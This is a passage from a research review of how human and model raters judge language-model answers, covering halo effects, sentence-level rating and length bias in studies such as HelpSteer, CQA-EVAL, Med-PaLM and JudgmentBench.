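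Both arguments are plausible, so it would help to have experts and lay readers rate the same texts. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports such ratings for SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.798 for whether a summary was consistent with the article but only 0.398 for relevance. Agreement between the experts and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers did not exceed 0.247 on any criterion.

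The experts agreed with each other much more about whether a summary was accurate than about whether it contained the right things. Their low agreement with the online workers doesn't show which group was right. The workers may have wanted different things from a summary than the experts did, or they may have been rushing. Neither group had asked for the summaries, so even the lay raters were not the intended readers.

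A more recent study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), compared clinically trained and lay raters on emotional support rather than padding. Both groups judged whether GPT-5.6's replies to people in distress endorsed the user's version of events, for instance by agreeing that someone else was to blame. The majority of lay raters spotted only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had found. Lay raters also found replies written like a friend's about as helpful as those written like a therapist's, although the friend-like replies endorsed the user's view more often.

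Chi and colleagues' results support using experts to find faults that readers can't see, such as a missing warning or a false claim about brown eggs. Readers are better placed to notice padding, since they usually know when they have read more than they wanted, even if they misjudge which parts mattered. It therefore seems sensible to have experts mark the errors and list what a full answer must contain, and to have intended readers mark what they would cut. If readers want to cut something that the experts consider essential, the answer may not have explained why it matters.

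Hwang and colleagues advise against always using specialists to check automated graders. If a grader is meant to represent general users, people with some knowledge of the field may be better suited to checking it, because specialists can have expectations that most users don't share.

### When the readers are experts

Some answers are meant for specialists, which removes part of the conflict. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 363 questions about the languages engineers use to design computer chips. The questions came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. For each question, they paired the human answer that the asker had accepted with an answer from one of four recent language models. Nineteen hardware engineers with one to three years of experience judged the pairs.

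The engineers found unnecessary background, summaries or irrelevant extensions in 69.1% of the models' answers and 5.8% of the human ones. Hu and colleagues call this verbosity, but it is closer to padding. The engineers also found repeated, overlapping or off-topic solutions in 65.7% of the models' answers and 4.4% of the human ones. Despite finding these faults more often in the models' answers, they preferred reading the model's answer for 58.3% of the questions and the human answer for 35.1%.

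Only one engineer judged each question, but a second person rated some of them again. The two sets of ratings agreed 91.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84 on average across the four criteria. That is unusually high for judgements of this kind, and it may be partly because the raters shared a low opinion of chatbots. Each answer had a label showing whether it came from a person or a model. Someone who saw only the labels and called every model's answer padded and every human answer concise would have matched the engineers' judgements of padding about 82% of the time, for a kappa of 0.63.

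## Whether raters can judge each criterion on its own

Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for cases where a rater's general impression of an answer influences its scores on separate criteria. For example, an engineer who expects chatbots to ramble may mark a chatbot's answer as padded without finding much to cut. Someone who likes the confident tone of the reply about boiling an egg may overlook the repeated boiling time, and someone annoyed by the protein figure may doubt that ten minutes is right.

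The term "halo effect" goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines it as the influence of an overall evaluation on judgements of single attributes, even when there is enough evidence to judge each one independently. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) gives the most important example for language models, which is mistaking fluent writing for true writing.

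If the halo effect is strong, scores on separate scales mostly repeat the overall verdict, and developers who pay for them learn little more. Good agreement between raters doesn't rule this out, because raters can share the same general impression. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how hospitals assess nurses, describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well but still showed halo effects.

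### Why a high correlation isn't proof

Correctness and helpfulness may be closely linked in HelpSteer2 because good answers tend to be good in several ways, though the link also looks like a halo effect. Suppose one model always gets its facts right and never pads, while another gets its facts right in one answer out of five and, independently, avoids padding in one out of five. If raters judge equal numbers of answers from each model without error, their scores for correctness and freedom from padding will still have a correlation of 0.67.

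Researchers can try to subtract the part of the correlation that comes from real quality, but the result depends heavily on how they do it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found raw correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between trained raters' scores for different traits of the same essays. After a statistical model adjusted for each essay's quality, the remaining correlations were 0.00 to 0.26. When the researchers fitted the model to the scores of human and language-model raters together, the remaining correlations for the same human raters were 0.36 to 0.59.

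A low correlation is also weak evidence that raters judged the criteria separately. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found correlations below 0.5 for most pairs of criteria across several text-writing tasks. But some qualities conflict. Complete answers are usually longer and so have more room for padding, so accurate scores for completeness and for freedom from padding might be negatively correlated. A halo effect would push that correlation up towards zero, making it look as if raters had judged the two independently.

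Some evidence suggests that people do tell qualities apart. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023. In it, 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them, rated answers from 21 models, and then scored their favourite answers on the same seven qualities. Models that did well on one quality tended to do well on the others. Even so, people who gave a quality relatively high priority also gave relatively high ratings to the models that other people had found strong on it. This link vanished when the researchers paired each priority with the scores for a different quality. If the scores had reflected only a general impression, the link would have been just as strong with the mismatched qualities.

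These are averages over many people, and freedom from padding was not one of the seven qualities. Chen and colleagues also found that people perceived longer answers as more "factual and informative", though the association was weak. Because the survey combined the two words in one question, it is unclear whether people trusted longer answers more or just learned more from them.

To isolate a halo effect, researchers have to change one quality of an answer and hold the others fixed. For instance, they can add the protein figure to the reply about eggs, which pads the reply without introducing an error. If raters who see the longer version score it lower for correctness than other raters score the shorter one, they are not judging correctness on its own.

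### Answers to the wrong question

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 texts, most written by language models, that summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. Online workers marked whether each text contained each of ten types of error: repetition, irrelevance, factual errors, self-contradiction, misrepresenting the request, wrong formatting, refusing a reasonable request, bad grammar, harmful content, and claims to be or do something a chatbot can't.

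Workers were instructed to judge each error separately where possible. If information was correct but unrelated to the request, like the protein figure, they were supposed to fail it on relevance and pass it on factual accuracy.

Rater agreement, measured by AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Refusals are easy to recognise, whereas checking facts takes effort. Most of these errors were rare, which inflates AC1.

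A different group of workers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered these scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The workers who had checked for errors also gave overall scores, which followed the errors more closely. Marking separate criteria first evidently changes the overall score. This may also have happened in HelpSteer3-Preference, where the scales came first.

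In the swap test, Hosking and colleagues showed some workers a request together with an answer the same model had written to a different request. Workers rated the swapped answer lower than the genuine one beside it more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked swapped answers as irrelevant more often and as repetitive no more often. But they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on which request the answer is paired with.

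The researchers suspect that workers decided early on that an answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it. Some workers may instead have misread the criterion. The instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, but workers could have marked a summary of the wrong news article as false because it is, in a sense, false as a summary of the right one. Misreading is a weaker explanation for the self-contradiction ratings, since a worker can check for self-contradiction by reading the answer alone.

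The swap is also a far bigger fault than ordinary padding, because it makes the whole answer irrelevant. One stray sentence about protein would presumably affect a rater's opinion of the boiling time much less.

### Confident and complicated wording

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. Workers checked 1,500 of these answers for errors. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves as a standard. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found repetition.

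| Hidden instruction | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Be assertive | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Use complex language | 3.2% | 15.2% |

According to the researchers, the assertive and complex answers contained more repetition, but workers did not notice. The confident or scholarly style seems to have kept them from seeing the padding.

The researchers' column is based on about 60 answers for each instruction, so its percentages represent roughly three, six and nine answers, and the increase down the column could be chance. The gap between the two columns is harder to explain by chance, but the researchers may have been stricter than the workers, and they admit that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased.

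Irrelevant material was less of a problem. Workers found it in 3.9% of assertive answers and the researchers in 5.3%, and neither style significantly affected the workers' judgements of relevance. Perhaps raters can spot an off-topic sentence on its own, but have to remember the earlier wording to notice a repetition. Fancier wording may also make the repeated point look new.

An appendix plotting scores against length shows that overall quality rose with length until repetition became common, and then fell. Nobody varied the length on purpose, so the longer answers may have scored well because they contained more of what people wanted. Workers reported more factual errors in the shortest and longest answers.

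### Rating one criterion at a time

If a rater's general impression carries over from one criterion to the next, asking about only one criterion should reduce the bias. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, tested this on 50 restaurant reviews and 36 job profiles, all short texts written by people. Online workers scored the texts from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation (which included conciseness), writing style, readability and overall quality. In one version of the task they scored a single criterion, and in the other they scored all five.

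Workers gave a text more similar scores across the five criteria when they scored all five together. The average variance across the criteria fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles. The average scores barely changed, so workers had not become harsher or more lenient.

Part of that fall has other causes. The researchers released the single-criterion tasks on different days, and a worker's mood or standards can shift between days, which spreads the scores out. They also paid two cents for one score and five cents for five, so workers who scored all five criteria together earned half as much per score and had more reason to rush. These workers also avoided the ends of the scale, so scores on the same criterion varied less from one text to another, by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles. A halo effect alone wouldn't cause this. Variation across criteria fell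 more, by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles, so a halo effect may explain part of the fall.

### From whole answers to single sentences

Rating a piece at a time might also weaken the influence of the rater's general impression, since the rater concentrates on a few words. The best-known evidence is *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), which compared two ways of judging whether 120 long summaries were faithful to the stories or medical papers they summarised. Three people either scored each summary as a whole or marked each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the clause marks.

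When raters scored individual clauses instead of whole summaries, the standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the main set of medical papers. For the stories, however, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study with different raters. Averaging many marks also reduces the spread. If three people marked 25 clauses at random, each saying yes 80% of the time, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, even though they agreed on individual clauses no more often than chance. The clause-level scores did rank the summarising systems in the same order as the whole-summary scores, with less uncertainty.

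Krishna and colleagues tested only faithfulness, which raters can check by comparing a clause with the source. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit extends to other criteria in a randomised comparison using medical answers. Physicians, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each answered 100 questions that patients had sent to an online health service, giving 300 answers.

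Six physicians rated the answers, with three rating each one. They scored how far they agreed that an answer was correct, was relevant to the question, and communicated the risks. For whole-answer rating, they scored the answer once on each criterion. For sentence-level rating, they saw the same answer with one sentence highlighted and scored that sentence in context, repeating this for up to six randomly chosen sentences. The physicians used both methods on the same answers and switched between them during the study, so the comparison doesn't depend on which people used which method.

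The researchers reduced the five-point scores to three levels (disagree, neutral and agree). They also combined the sentence scores into one yes or no for each answer, which gives the last column of the table. The figures are Randolph's kappa.

| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined into yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
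| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

With three labels, these figures mean that two physicians agreed on relevance about 81% of the time for whole answers, but only about 55% of the time for sentences. On correctness, they agreed more often for sentences (about 93%) than for whole answers (about 83%).

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a factual error is contained in one sentence, whereas relevance depends on several parts of the text. Some physicians' comments fit that explanation. One called the highlighted text "kind of tricky" because it had to be read in context. Bologna and colleagues recommend rating correctness sentence by sentence and relevance for the whole answer.

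### What "relevant" meant

The poor result for relevance may be due to how it was defined rather than to any difficulty raters have in finding padding sentence by sentence. An answer counted as relevant only if it addressed all the concerns in the question, provided the requested details and contained nothing unrelated. The first two requirements are about completeness, and only the third is about padding.

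One patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane was like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. A sentence saying that it isn't an antibiotic deals with only half the question. One physician could call that sentence relevant because it is on topic, and another could mark it down for ignoring the baby, without claiming that it is padding.

The physicians even seem to have disagreed with themselves. Each rated six answers a second time at the end of the study. They repeated their relevance ratings 86% of the time for whole answers and 64% of the time for sentences. As the researchers say, six answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but an unclear definition would produce such a drop. Self-consistency on correctness also fell, from 97% to 86%, although different physicians agreed with one another more.

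The rule for combining sentence ratings also prevents padding from counting. An answer is incorrect if any rated sentence is incorrect, and relevant if at least one is relevant. The five-sentence reply about eggs is incorrect because of the claim about brown eggs and relevant because it gives the boiling time. Adding ten sentences about protein would change neither rating.

Physicians disagreed about a third of the time on whether an answer had even one relevant sentence (a kappa of 0.29 for two labels). Such a lenient rule should produce almost complete agreement, because nearly every answer contains something relevant. Some physicians were probably holding each sentence to the standard for a whole answer.

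### Why the physicians' answers scored higher by sentence

When raters judged whole answers, those written by physicians scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When raters judged single sentences, physicians scored 0.99, GPT-4 0.98 and Llama 0.93. Bologna and colleagues think that raters took the models' longer answers for better-informed ones, and that rating by sentence removed this bias. If so, length produced a halo effect, which would be a strong argument for sentence-level rating.

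They present it as a hypothesis, and the lengths don't support it very well. The physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-4's 124 and Llama's 170. GPT-4's answers were much closer in length to the physicians' than to Llama's, but GPT-4 and Llama had almost the same whole-answer score. Something else about the models' writing, such as its style or how fully it explained things, may have mattered more.

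Averaging over sentences could also explain much of the change in scores. The sentence-level scores for relevance ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, which is far too low if one relevant sentence is enough for an answer to count as relevant, so these system scores look more like averages over sentences. Suppose that 22% of the physicians' answers had an error, and that each error was in one sentence out of six. The whole-answer score would be 0.78 and the sentence average would be 0.96, even if the raters had no bias. For GPT-4, the same calculation turns a whole-answer score of 0.92 into a sentence average of 0.99, close to the actual 0.98. It fails for Llama, whose score stayed at 0.93 instead of rising to 0.99, perhaps because its faulty answers had several faulty sentences.

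Omissions are another possible cause. A physician who notices that a short answer lacks a warning may hesitate to call it correct, even though no sentence in it is false. The correctness score would then partly reflect completeness. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give raters a shorter and a longer version of the same answer, with the same facts and the same errors.

The relevance scores also fit poorly with the length hypothesis. The physicians' answers, which the researchers describe as shorter and more to the point, got the lowest relevance scores by both methods. They scored 0.70 against 0.91 and 0.94 when rated as whole answers, and 0.64 against 0.79 and 0.74 when rated sentence by sentence. If rating one sentence at a time removes a bias towards length, it should have helped the physicians' answers here too. It is more likely that raters gave higher relevance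 scores to answers that covered more. These scores would have misled a developer who used them to look for padding.

### The cost of rating by sentence

The physicians took an average of 460 seconds per answer to rate six sentences and 239 seconds to rate the whole answer. They found rating sentences harder and more mentally demanding but less frustrating, and they were about equally confident in their ratings either way.

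Rating three sentences instead of six cuts the time to about that of rating the whole answer. Scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from six, and on correctness they varied less between raters than whole-answer scores did. But the three sentences are among the six, so the two averages would correlate at about 0.7 even if the scores of the sentences in an answer were unrelated to each other.

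Sampling works for estimating a system's accuracy over many answers. It is riskier for judging one answer, since a sample of three sentences from the reply about eggs would miss the claim about brown eggs 40% of the time.

### Keeping the criteria apart

The most direct remedy is to have different raters judge each criterion. A 2017 competition for systems that turn restaurant data into sentences came close to this. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), the organisers collected ratings of quality and naturalness separately, and hid the original data from workers who were rating naturalness. Those workers could not mark a sentence down for leaving out the price range, because they could not see whether the data included one.

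A project could separate judgements of facts and padding in a similar way. One rater could check a plain list of the answer's claims, without seeing its confident tone or layout, and another could read the answer with the question and mark what to cut. The second rater would still need to see the whole answer, so their overall impression of it could affect their judgements of padding.

Using separate raters for different criteria costs more. Ito and Kashima paid twice as much to collect five scores separately as to collect them together. Some projects already divide criteria among raters for other reasons. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of language models in Russian, used different panels because some criteria required specialist knowledge.

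Correcting the scores afterwards is cheaper than collecting separate ratings, but it isn't reliable enough to replace them. Ito and Kashima assumed that each worker has a general impression of each text, and built a statistical model that estimates the separate qualities after allowing for it. They treated the average of 100 single-criterion scores as the truth. For organisation, with ten workers per text, the correction raised the rank correlation with the truth from 0.14 to 0.35 for reviews and from 0.55 to 0.70 for profiles. With six workers, it lowered the correlation for profiles from 0.55 to 0.47.

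Clearer definitions and examples take almost no effort to write. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), trained raters at Amazon scored 5,364 answers on six criteria, including conciseness, defined as having no irrelevant content. The guidelines' example of low conciseness was the answer "Adlai Stevenson lost the presidential race in 1954" to the question of who was US president in 1954. That answer is short, but it doesn't address the question and is false, because there was no presidential election that year. A rater who learned from it could reasonably conclude that conciseness includes being right. A better example would name the correct president and add a true but irrelevant sentence.

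Raters agreed poorly on conciseness by one measure, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 against 0.47 for completeness. But all three raters gave the same score for conciseness 88% of the time, compared with 67% for completeness. Nearly every answer evidently got the same conciseness score, so raters had little chance to show that they could find padding, and the low alpha doesn't show that they were confused about it.

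Deliberately flawed answers could show whether raters judge each criterion on its own, provided each answer has only one flaw. The Amazon project used attention checks such as an answer to a different question or sentences with the words in reverse order. These catch careless raters, but they ruin several qualities at once, so they can't show whether a careful rater judges the criteria separately. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech, used a more informative design. The researchers made each recording to target one quality, and three linguists rated it on every quality that applied, so any spillover would show up in the other scores. The researchers reported none, though their raters were professionals who had refined the guidelines together after a trial on 50 recordings.

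The same design would suit written answers. Raters could score three versions of the reply about eggs: one with only the repeated sentence added, one with only the protein figure and one with only the false claim about brown eggs. If the repeated sentence lowers the correctness score, the size of the drop measures the halo effect, and the project can use it to decide whether separate raters are worth the money.

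## How raters weigh information against length

A rater may prefer a five-sentence reply about boiling an egg to "About ten minutes" because they want its advice about cold water, or just because they assume that a longer answer is more thorough. A model trained on such preferences will learn to add useful content in the first case and padding in the second.

Length bias is the tendency to score longer answers higher when the extra length adds nothing of value. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gives the example of raters preferring an answer that makes two points and then paraphrases them over one that makes the same two points without the paraphrases.

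*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of model answers in several languages, found that people slightly favoured the longer of two answers. This tendency grew with the gap in length, then weakened once the gap passed 100 words. *Peering Through Preferences* found no discernible difference in average length between the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. Neither study deliberately varied length, so they can't separate its effect from that of content. The longer answers may have contained more useful information or more mistakes.

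Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of content in two ways. They can use regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much length and the separate scores each contribute to overall verdicts. Or they can lengthen or shorten an answer and see whether the verdict changes.

### Predicting the overall verdict

If researchers had accurate scores for everything raters valued in an answer, knowing its length would help predict the rating only if length itself impressed or annoyed raters. Real scores always miss something, and when the missing quality tends to make answers longer, its effect will appear in a regression as an effect of length.

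Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, collected 1,200 answers to 300 questions from the Reddit forum for simple explanations. People had written half of them and ChatGPT the other half. Three online workers scored each answer from 0 to 3 for overall acceptability and from 0 to 3 for factuality. They also scored the amount of information from −1 (not enough) to 1 (too much), and formality from −1 (too casual) to 1 (too formal). The researchers then worked out how much acceptability an answer loses for falling short of the ideal on each criterion:

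acceptability = 3 − 2.048 × (3 − factuality) / 3 − 0.739 × |information| − 0.335 × |formality|

The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores the sign. Its predictions correlated at 0.853 with the workers' scores on answers held back for testing.

Kamoda and colleagues conclude that factuality matters about three times as much as the amount of information, based on comparing an entirely false answer with one that has too much or too little information. A one-point drop in factuality lowers the rating by 0.68, slightly less than having the wrong amount of information does.

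Suppose raters give the reply about eggs a 2 for factuality, because of the claim about brown eggs, and a 1 for information, because it says too much. If the formality is right, the formula predicts an acceptability of 1.58. "About ten minutes", with a 3 for factuality and a −1 for information, gets 2.26. Correcting the claim about brown eggs would raise the long reply to 2.26 as well, so the formula gives a padded answer the same score as one that is too brief.

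That tie follows from the researchers' assumption, built into the formula, that too much and too little information do equal harm. The workers' scores distinguished the two faults, so a formula with a separate weight for each could have tested the assumption. The data may also contain little evidence about padding. The human answers tended to have too little information, while ChatGPT's usually had about the right amount, so the weight of 0.739 probably reflects a dislike of brief answers more than of padded ones. The formula has no term for length, so it can't detect length bias.

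*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used more criteria and a much larger collection of preferences. It combined three existing datasets into 1.3 million comparisons of long answers and fitted a regression to a sample of about 5,000. The table gives the weight of each criterion. A positive weight means that, with the other scores equal, people tended to choose the answer that scored higher on that criterion.

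| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.591 |
| Completeness | 0.407 |
| Conciseness | 0.175 |
| Use of examples | 0.121 |
| Fluency | 0.092 |
| Factuality | 0.052 |
| Specificity | 0.042 |
| Grammar | −0.038 |
| Relevance | −0.308 |

People seem to have preferred complete answers and, to a lesser extent, concise ones. But people supplied only the preferences. Software and language models scored the answers on the nine criteria, and some of those scores are poor measures of what their names suggest. For example, the conciseness score depends on lexical density, which is roughly the share of words that carry content, unlike "the" and "of". The sentence "A large egg contains about six grams of protein" is dense by that standard, so it could raise the conciseness score of an answer that would be better without it.

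The negative weight for relevance is odd because it implies that people preferred less relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy, overly detailed answers may have scored well for relevance and still lost. The negative weight could also arise because relevance overlaps with completeness and coherence. When criteria overlap, a regression can give one too large a weight and another a negative weight to compensate.

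Factuality has the largest weight in Kamoda and colleagues' formula and one of the smallest in *LFQA-HP-1M*. Kamoda and colleagues gave their workers ten web pages per question for checking facts and had them score factuality explicitly. About 70% of the sample in *LFQA-HP-1M* comes from votes on Reddit and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where readers can vote for any reason and may never check a claim. How much a criterion appears to matter evidently depends on whether raters can judge it.

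### Longer answers in the clinic

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, included length in a regression. They analysed 26,804 choices between two model answers to clinical questions, made by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians, who didn't know which models had written the answers, also scored answers from −2 to 2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. The answers they preferred were systematically longer than the ones they rejected.

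The researchers tested how well different groups of features predicted the clinicians' choices in 5,168 comparisons with complete data. They measured this with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features are no help and 1 when they predict every choice perfectly. Accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551, length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588, and all the features together gave 0.731.

Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and conclude that these features influenced clinicians slightly more than safety did. The label seems wrong for completeness, since a clinical answer that omits a warning is worse in substance. The researchers also report one figure for all three features, so how much length contributed is unclear.

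Each of the two groups of features explains most of what the other explains. Adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness raises the pseudo-R² by 0.18, and adding accuracy and harmlessness to the surface features raises it by 0.14. As with the scores in HelpSteer2, this overlap could come from a real link between the qualities or from a halo effect.

The title's claim that preferred answers were not safer also needs some qualification. By their own scores, clinicians chose the safer answer in 54.0% of comparisons and the more harmful one in only 4.0%. In the remaining 42.0%, they scored the two answers as equally harmless. Clinicians therefore nearly always chose the safer answer when they saw a difference in safety, and something else, possibly length, decided the tied comparisons.

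The mismatch is clearer in comparisons of whole systems. The model that clinicians preferred most got a negative score for harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up. Longer answers also got negative scores more often than shorter ones (49.7% against 22.6%). But the models had not all answered the same questions, and long answers may have been more common on difficult cases, where every model makes more mistakes. Neither comparison shows that the longer of two answers to the same question was usually more dangerous.

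### Adjusting a ranking for length

Some public rankings use regression to remove the effect of length. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. To turn the votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a strength and predicts who will win from the difference in strength. In 2024 the site introduced a style adjustment, which adds terms for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold type:

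log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × (difference in length) + terms for formatting

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. The votes determine both c and the strengths. If longer answers tend to win after allowing for which system wrote them, c will be positive. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, which estimate how the systems would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

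AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model picks the better answer, has a similar correction. It fits a regression with a term for length and then drops that term (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*). The correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which suggests that the language model had favored longer answers more than human voters do.

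These adjustments can't distinguish padding from useful additions, because both make an answer longer. Suppose system A always adds something as useful as the advice about cold water, system B never does, and voters choose A 60% of the time. If useful additions and length go together throughout the data, the regression can't separate their effects. It might attribute three quarters of A's advantage in log-odds to length, leaving A with an adjusted win rate of about 52.5%. The ranking would then show the systems as nearly equal, although voters had good reason to prefer A.

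*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) suggests that this is a real danger. It argues that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information, at least when a language model is the judge. It measures information by how hard the text is to predict. By that measure, repeating the boiling time adds very little, but the protein figure adds information, as the advice about cold water does, even if the cook has no use for the figure.

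The same paper proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This stops a system from winning through length alone but still gives it credit for saying more in the same space. However, a system gets no credit for choosing a better length, such as answering in three words when a question needs only three.

### More complete but less accurate

Researchers can ask raters about omissions and unnecessary content separately, rather than infer their views from a regression. Google did this when it tested Med-PaLM 2, a language model for medicine. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), physicians compared the model's answers with other physicians' answers to the same 1,066 questions.

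| Which answer has the fault? | Med-PaLM 2's | The physician's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits more information | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| Has more inaccurate or irrelevant information | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |

Med-PaLM 2 therefore won easily on completeness and lost on inaccurate or irrelevant content. The physicians marked it down for that content even though they found its answers more complete, which is evidence against a strong halo effect. But the second question combines inaccuracy and irrelevance, so a physician who ticked it for the reply about eggs might have objected to the false claim about brown eggs or to the true but irrelevant one about protein.

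An earlier version of the model, Med-PaLM, shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes how Google made it by adapting a general model, Flan-PaLM, to medicine. The adaptation reduced the share of answers missing important information from 47.2% to 15.1%, close to the 11.1% for clinicians. But the share with incorrect or inappropriate content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, compared with 1.4% for clinicians. Longer answers have more chances to be wrong, and raters who care mainly about completeness will not discourage the extra content.

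### Lengthening answers on purpose

Researchers can learn more about length bias by changing the length of an answer themselves. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried this with 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena visitors. They had GPT-4o answer each question, lengthen the answer while changing "nothing else", and then shorten the long version again. Raters compared the long version with the re-shortened one, so neither had the advantage of being an original.

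Three online workers judged each pair and had to justify their choices, with ties allowed. The majority preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time. That figure appears to exclude 11 pairs on which the workers tied or split three ways, which would leave 30 wins for the longer version and 59 for the shorter one. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The workers as a group leaned towards brevity, but they often disagreed on particular pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement figure implies that all three workers made the same choice on only about one in six of the decided pairs, roughly what random picks would produce. One rater's judgment of a padded answer would therefore be a poor predictor of another's.

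The added words included details that some readers could use. In one example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise grew to include jogging, cycling, "at least 30 minutes daily" and a stress hormone. The workers were therefore rejecting some useful information along with the padding. They may also have disliked the style, because the longer version replaced "reduces stress" with "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress".

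Four reward models judged the same kind of pairs and preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. Jahan and colleagues' data also suggest that models favour length more than people do. GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with people's choices. Padding in a trained model's answers may therefore come partly from the reward model exaggerating a weak pattern in its training data, and not only from raters' preferences.

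Correcting the reward models for length did little to bring their choices closer to people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on 1,000 examples in which a lengthened answer was labelled the worse one. The models' preference for longer answers fell by 15.2 percentage points, but their disagreement with the human majority fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance. The corrected models chose short answers more often, but apparently not on the pairs where people had chosen them.

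### Lawyers and long documents

Lawyers responded to length very differently. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to produce documents at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a counter-argument or a checklist for a transaction. When 51 lawyers compared documents from different levels, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. The higher-level document was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so length could explain much of their preference.

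To find out, the researchers asked twelve of the lawyers to judge again. They left each excellent document unchanged and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. In 300 of these comparisons, the lawyers preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

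Yang and colleagues then estimated how much of the original preference was due to length. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it. If Q is the effect of quality and L the effect of length, both in percentage points, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length would then account for about 66% of the lawyers' original preference for the excellent documents. With only 12 lawyers the estimate is imprecise, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

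Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate does not separate length bias from substance, and even an exact figure would not do so. They told the model to write a longer document rather than to add filler, and one that grows from 600 words to 1,400 will probably cover more points. Lawyers who changed their minds may have found analysis that the shorter version left out.

Two other results make it more plausible that some lawyers used length as a shortcut. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, which is not long for reading two legal documents. And in the original comparisons, lawyers picked the higher-quality document about as often when the gap between the documents was smallest (64.0%) as when it was largest (65.7%). A lawyer who glances at two documents and picks the longer one would produce that pattern, but so might a careful lawyer who likes extra analysis only up to a point.

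This weakens a result that would otherwise favour overall verdicts. The same study had lawyers score documents against detailed checklists, and the better document scored higher only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for direct choices. But always choosing the longer document would have been right 99.3% of the time. The checklists may have done worse partly because they gave lawyers less opportunity to reward length.

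### A test with filler and cuts

An experiment that separates length from substance needs some pairs in which the longer answer is better and some in which it is not. Soumik (2026) built both kinds in *Judging the Judges* to test five language models as judges. For 50 expansion pairs, a model elaborated on a short answer without adding facts. For 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, ending at a complete sentence.

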